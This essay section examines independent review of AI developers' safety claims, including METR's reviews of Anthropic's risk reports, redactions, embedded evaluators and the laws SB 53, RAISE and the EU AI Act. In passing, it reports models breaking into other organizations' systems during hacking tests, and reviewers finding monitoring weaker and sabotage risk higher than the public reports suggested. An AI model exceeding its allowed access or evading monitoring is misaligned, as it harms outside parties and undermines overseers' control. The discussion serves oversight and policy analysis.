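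An auditor of a vehicle safety case checks whether the evidence supports each step of the developer's argument. UL 4600, a US standard for these arguments, calls for an independent assessment but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. A successful audit can show that the argument is complete and well supported, but the public still needs crash counts and mileage to know how the vehicles perform. The developer normally hires the auditor and can announce a pass without publishing the faults the auditor found.

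The auditor's main power is to refuse to sign, but this does little good if the auditor doesn't use it. In the Nimrod case, the independent adviser approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began inviting outside reviews of its risk reports in 2025. In a pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that could help people misuse AI, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit. METR read the redacted passages and commented on whether Anthropic had been right to cut them. METR (2026) did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6, judging the redactions on four criteria. Readers still couldn't see the redacted text, but they had an outside opinion on whether they needed it.

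METR was more critical of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, one of the regular reports the company introduced with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

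METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Readers can therefore see the original faults even if Anthropic removes them from the public report.

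The biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the part of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material. Over two months, Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions. SecureBio agreed with the company's risk ratings.

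In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment, the danger of models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did neither and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

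The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but, according to 春夏冬, thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They didn't think the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading examples in the private version of the report of worrying behavior by models and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded, they rated the monitoring as weaker, and some risks of sabotage as higher, than the public version suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld.

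This is good evidence that the redactions made the company's safeguards look better than they were, whether or not Anthropic intended that. It also shows the value of a reviewer who has read both versions. But a veto weakens this kind of evidence even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't be sure they would have heard about a harsher review. Anthropic's willingness to allow these criticisms reduces that worry.

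METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to METR's summary in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had not withheld anything important to the report's conclusions.

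### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR was getting roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders would study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

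Under the terms described in 春夏冬, six METR employees received company computers, office space, and access to internal tools and systems. They can watch how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards operate, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, and the internal design of its models. It argues that the design would be damaging if leaked and is rarely relevant to risk, but it can approve exceptions. The six work under an enforceable contract and may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

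METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of them. If Anthropic stretched a category to remove an embarrassing finding, METR couldn't publish the finding, though it could say that it disagreed with the cut. METR can also say how much access it actually got.

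These terms are considerably better than a veto, but METR's reports that autumn didn't test them. The October 20 review came out under the older terms. Two more reports followed on November 5, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both, a much broader right than the one it had announced.

The more important of the two is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data from training and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

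Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. An analysis of test scores gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

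Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said the redactions made readers depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The private evidence also differed from what Anthropic told the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and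 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement may have been true, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two and that Anthropic thought two plausible. That matters because the company's threshold for dangerous AI research is based on a doubling in the pace of progress. The other report of November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

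A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne's argument is strong, because Anthropic says it worries that rivals might learn its methods, and a confidential copy wouldn't go to them. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, but it already accepts that risk with METR.

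### Independence and the duty to allow checks

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

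METR has a smaller financial conflict of interest than some other outside checkers. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, though it would prefer the money to come from governments or a pooled fund. Under Anthropic's definition, an independent checker can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR discloses that AI companies have given it access to models and free usage, which it needs for its research.

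Gyges is right that METR can criticize Anthropic but can't order it to do anything. METR may also have reason to stay on good terms with the company. But it publicly called the February evidence inadequate and drew attention to the August wording, and a captured reviewer would probably have avoided both. The larger weakness is that this candor depends on who works at METR and on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

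Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions are met. As Williams and Freund explain, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, the same high bar as in Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model. Anthropic must also consider the report "significantly redacted". An independent reviewer then assesses whether the redactions materially change the conclusions. Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met, so it can avoid this review by deciding that its redactions are minor. Separately, an outsider checks each year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

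Anthropic defended the narrow rule by saying that no well-established organizations existed to do broader reviews. It has since allowed more reviews than the rule requires. METR reviewed the February report even though Anthropic said its own models were well below the "highly capable" level. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists later changes to the policy's provisions on redaction and review. Reviews beyond the requirement are voluntary, so readers can't count on one after a bad year, when they would need it most.

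Access also doesn't help much if the company hasn't made a clear claim. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about outside evaluation.

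Cotra's objection is persuasive for predictions about future models, but outsiders can check many simpler facts, such as whether a safeguard was switched on. Even preparing for a check can reveal such facts. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. The company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

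In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Collecting transcripts for METR improved the public record, even though METR didn't find the incident itself.

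### What the new laws punish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to state in their transparency reports how far outsiders took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require any developer to hire an outside evaluator. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

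The law forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer for a misleading statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework.

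The rule on misleading statements covers only the parts of a system card about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A misleading account of biological weapons tests could therefore break the rule, but a misleading account of how a model treats suicidal users probably wouldn't. The fine is also small: $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the stricter duties begin. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit might deter such a company more than the fine.

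New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but stricter in some respects, while the European Union relies more on confidential reports to a regulator.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for general-purpose models |
| Deadline for incident reports | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity, under the Code of Practice |
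| False statements | Penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Penalty for false statements | Fine for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Europe's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can demand documents, test models itself and restrict their sale. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million. These powers are much stronger than California's, but they mainly help the regulator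 learn the truth, and the public may never see what it learns.

Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The company treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as its own view of good practice, which can go beyond the law or differ from it. Separating the two also has a legal advantage, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes every ambitious promise in that framework a possible violation. Anthropic can keep its enforceable promises in the compliance framework and set difficult goals in the scaling policy.

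The separation may encourage the company to keep ambitious goals it would otherwise delete. But it also means the state most directly enforces a different document from the one the public knows best. Anthropic still faces legal risk over what it says in the voluntary policy, because a false description of how it manages catastrophic risk could break the rule on misleading statements.

Little direct evidence exists on the quality of what companies file, partly because some filings are confidential. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match the summaries that California requires and the reports that companies give the EU's AI Office. If so, METR's reviews of the Risk Reports offer an indirect view of what regulators receive. The February report covered the right subject and reached a conclusion METR accepted, but its evidence was weak and it contained a counting error.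 An official who only checked that the report addressed each required topic would have missed both problems.

### Lawsuits over misleading statements

General consumer law can apply to statements that SB 53 doesn't cover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In 2023, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI over possible harm to consumers, including false statements that its chatbot made about real people. In October 2026, state attorneys general sued the company. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the claims in a complaint are only allegations until a court rules on them.

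A case of this kind tests safety disclosure only if the government relies on what the company published, for example by comparing a sentence in a system card with internal results that contradict it. A claim that a chatbot harmed a user can succeed or fail whether or not the company's published documents were accurate, so a victory for either side would be weak evidence about system cards unless the court ruled on one.

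### Whether liability makes companies less candid

The main argument against legal liability is that it makes precise statements risky. If a company publishes a failure rate that has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and an error would cost it $50 million in penalties and lawsuits, the expected legal cost is $1 million. Writing "we test our products rigorously" costs almost nothing, because US courts usually treat vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. A cautious lawyer would choose the vague sentence even if everyone at the company believed the figure.

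Publishing an accurate figure can also create legal risk. If a company reports that its new model handles conversations about self-harm worse than the old one, the family of a user who died could cite the report as evidence that the company knew about the problem. The family would not have that evidence if the company had never run the test.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the argument for it. Dyer and colleagues found that exposure to lawsuits explained little of the growth in boilerplate in US annual reports. Waymo's lawyerly edits in 2020 fit the argument better, but nobody outside the company knows why it made them. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept publishing unflattering results after SB 53 took effect.

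Anthropic made one especially awkward disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic added that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors and used the unfiltered model. The company used another model to search the affected conversations and flag those that were high risk. It flagged 1,197, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

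A company mainly afraid of lawsuits would have been unlikely to volunteer the point about malicious contractors. But SB 53 could also have encouraged the disclosure, since leaving earlier claims about the filters uncorrected might have misled readers. The case shows that a company that has chosen to make openness part of its reputation can be candid while facing legal liability, but it can't show what other companies left out.

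The effect of liability probably depends on whether silence is also risky. Silence is risky under SB 53 because the law penalizes missing documents and the word "misleading" can cover a true statement that leaves out something essential. But a company can still fill a required document with boilerplate.

One remedy is to protect companies from liability for disclosures they make in good faith. In the invented example, this would remove most of the $1 million legal cost for an honest company while leaving a company that lied still liable. But bad faith is hard to prove. If prosecutors could prove it in only one case in five, the protection would also remove most of the risk for companies that lied.

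Congress has passed two laws that limit companies' liability for what they disclose. A 1995 securities law protects companies' forecasts if they come with "meaningful cautionary statements", which gives companies a reason to add warnings whether or not investors find them useful. A 1998 law protected companies' statements about the year 2000 computer bug, because Congress worried that fear of lawsuits would stop them from sharing what they knew. Someone who sued over a false statement had to show that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless. The company generally remained liable if its product failed.

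The 1998 law is the better model for safety disclosures because it protected the sharing of information without excusing the failure itself. SB 53 similarly exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but only from its own penalties, so a private plaintiff could still use a candid test result against the company that published it. A broader protection could cover this case, provided it applied only to specific results that the company published promptly and let an outsider check. Otherwise companies could claim protection for slogans, or for figures whose evidence nobody else had seen.
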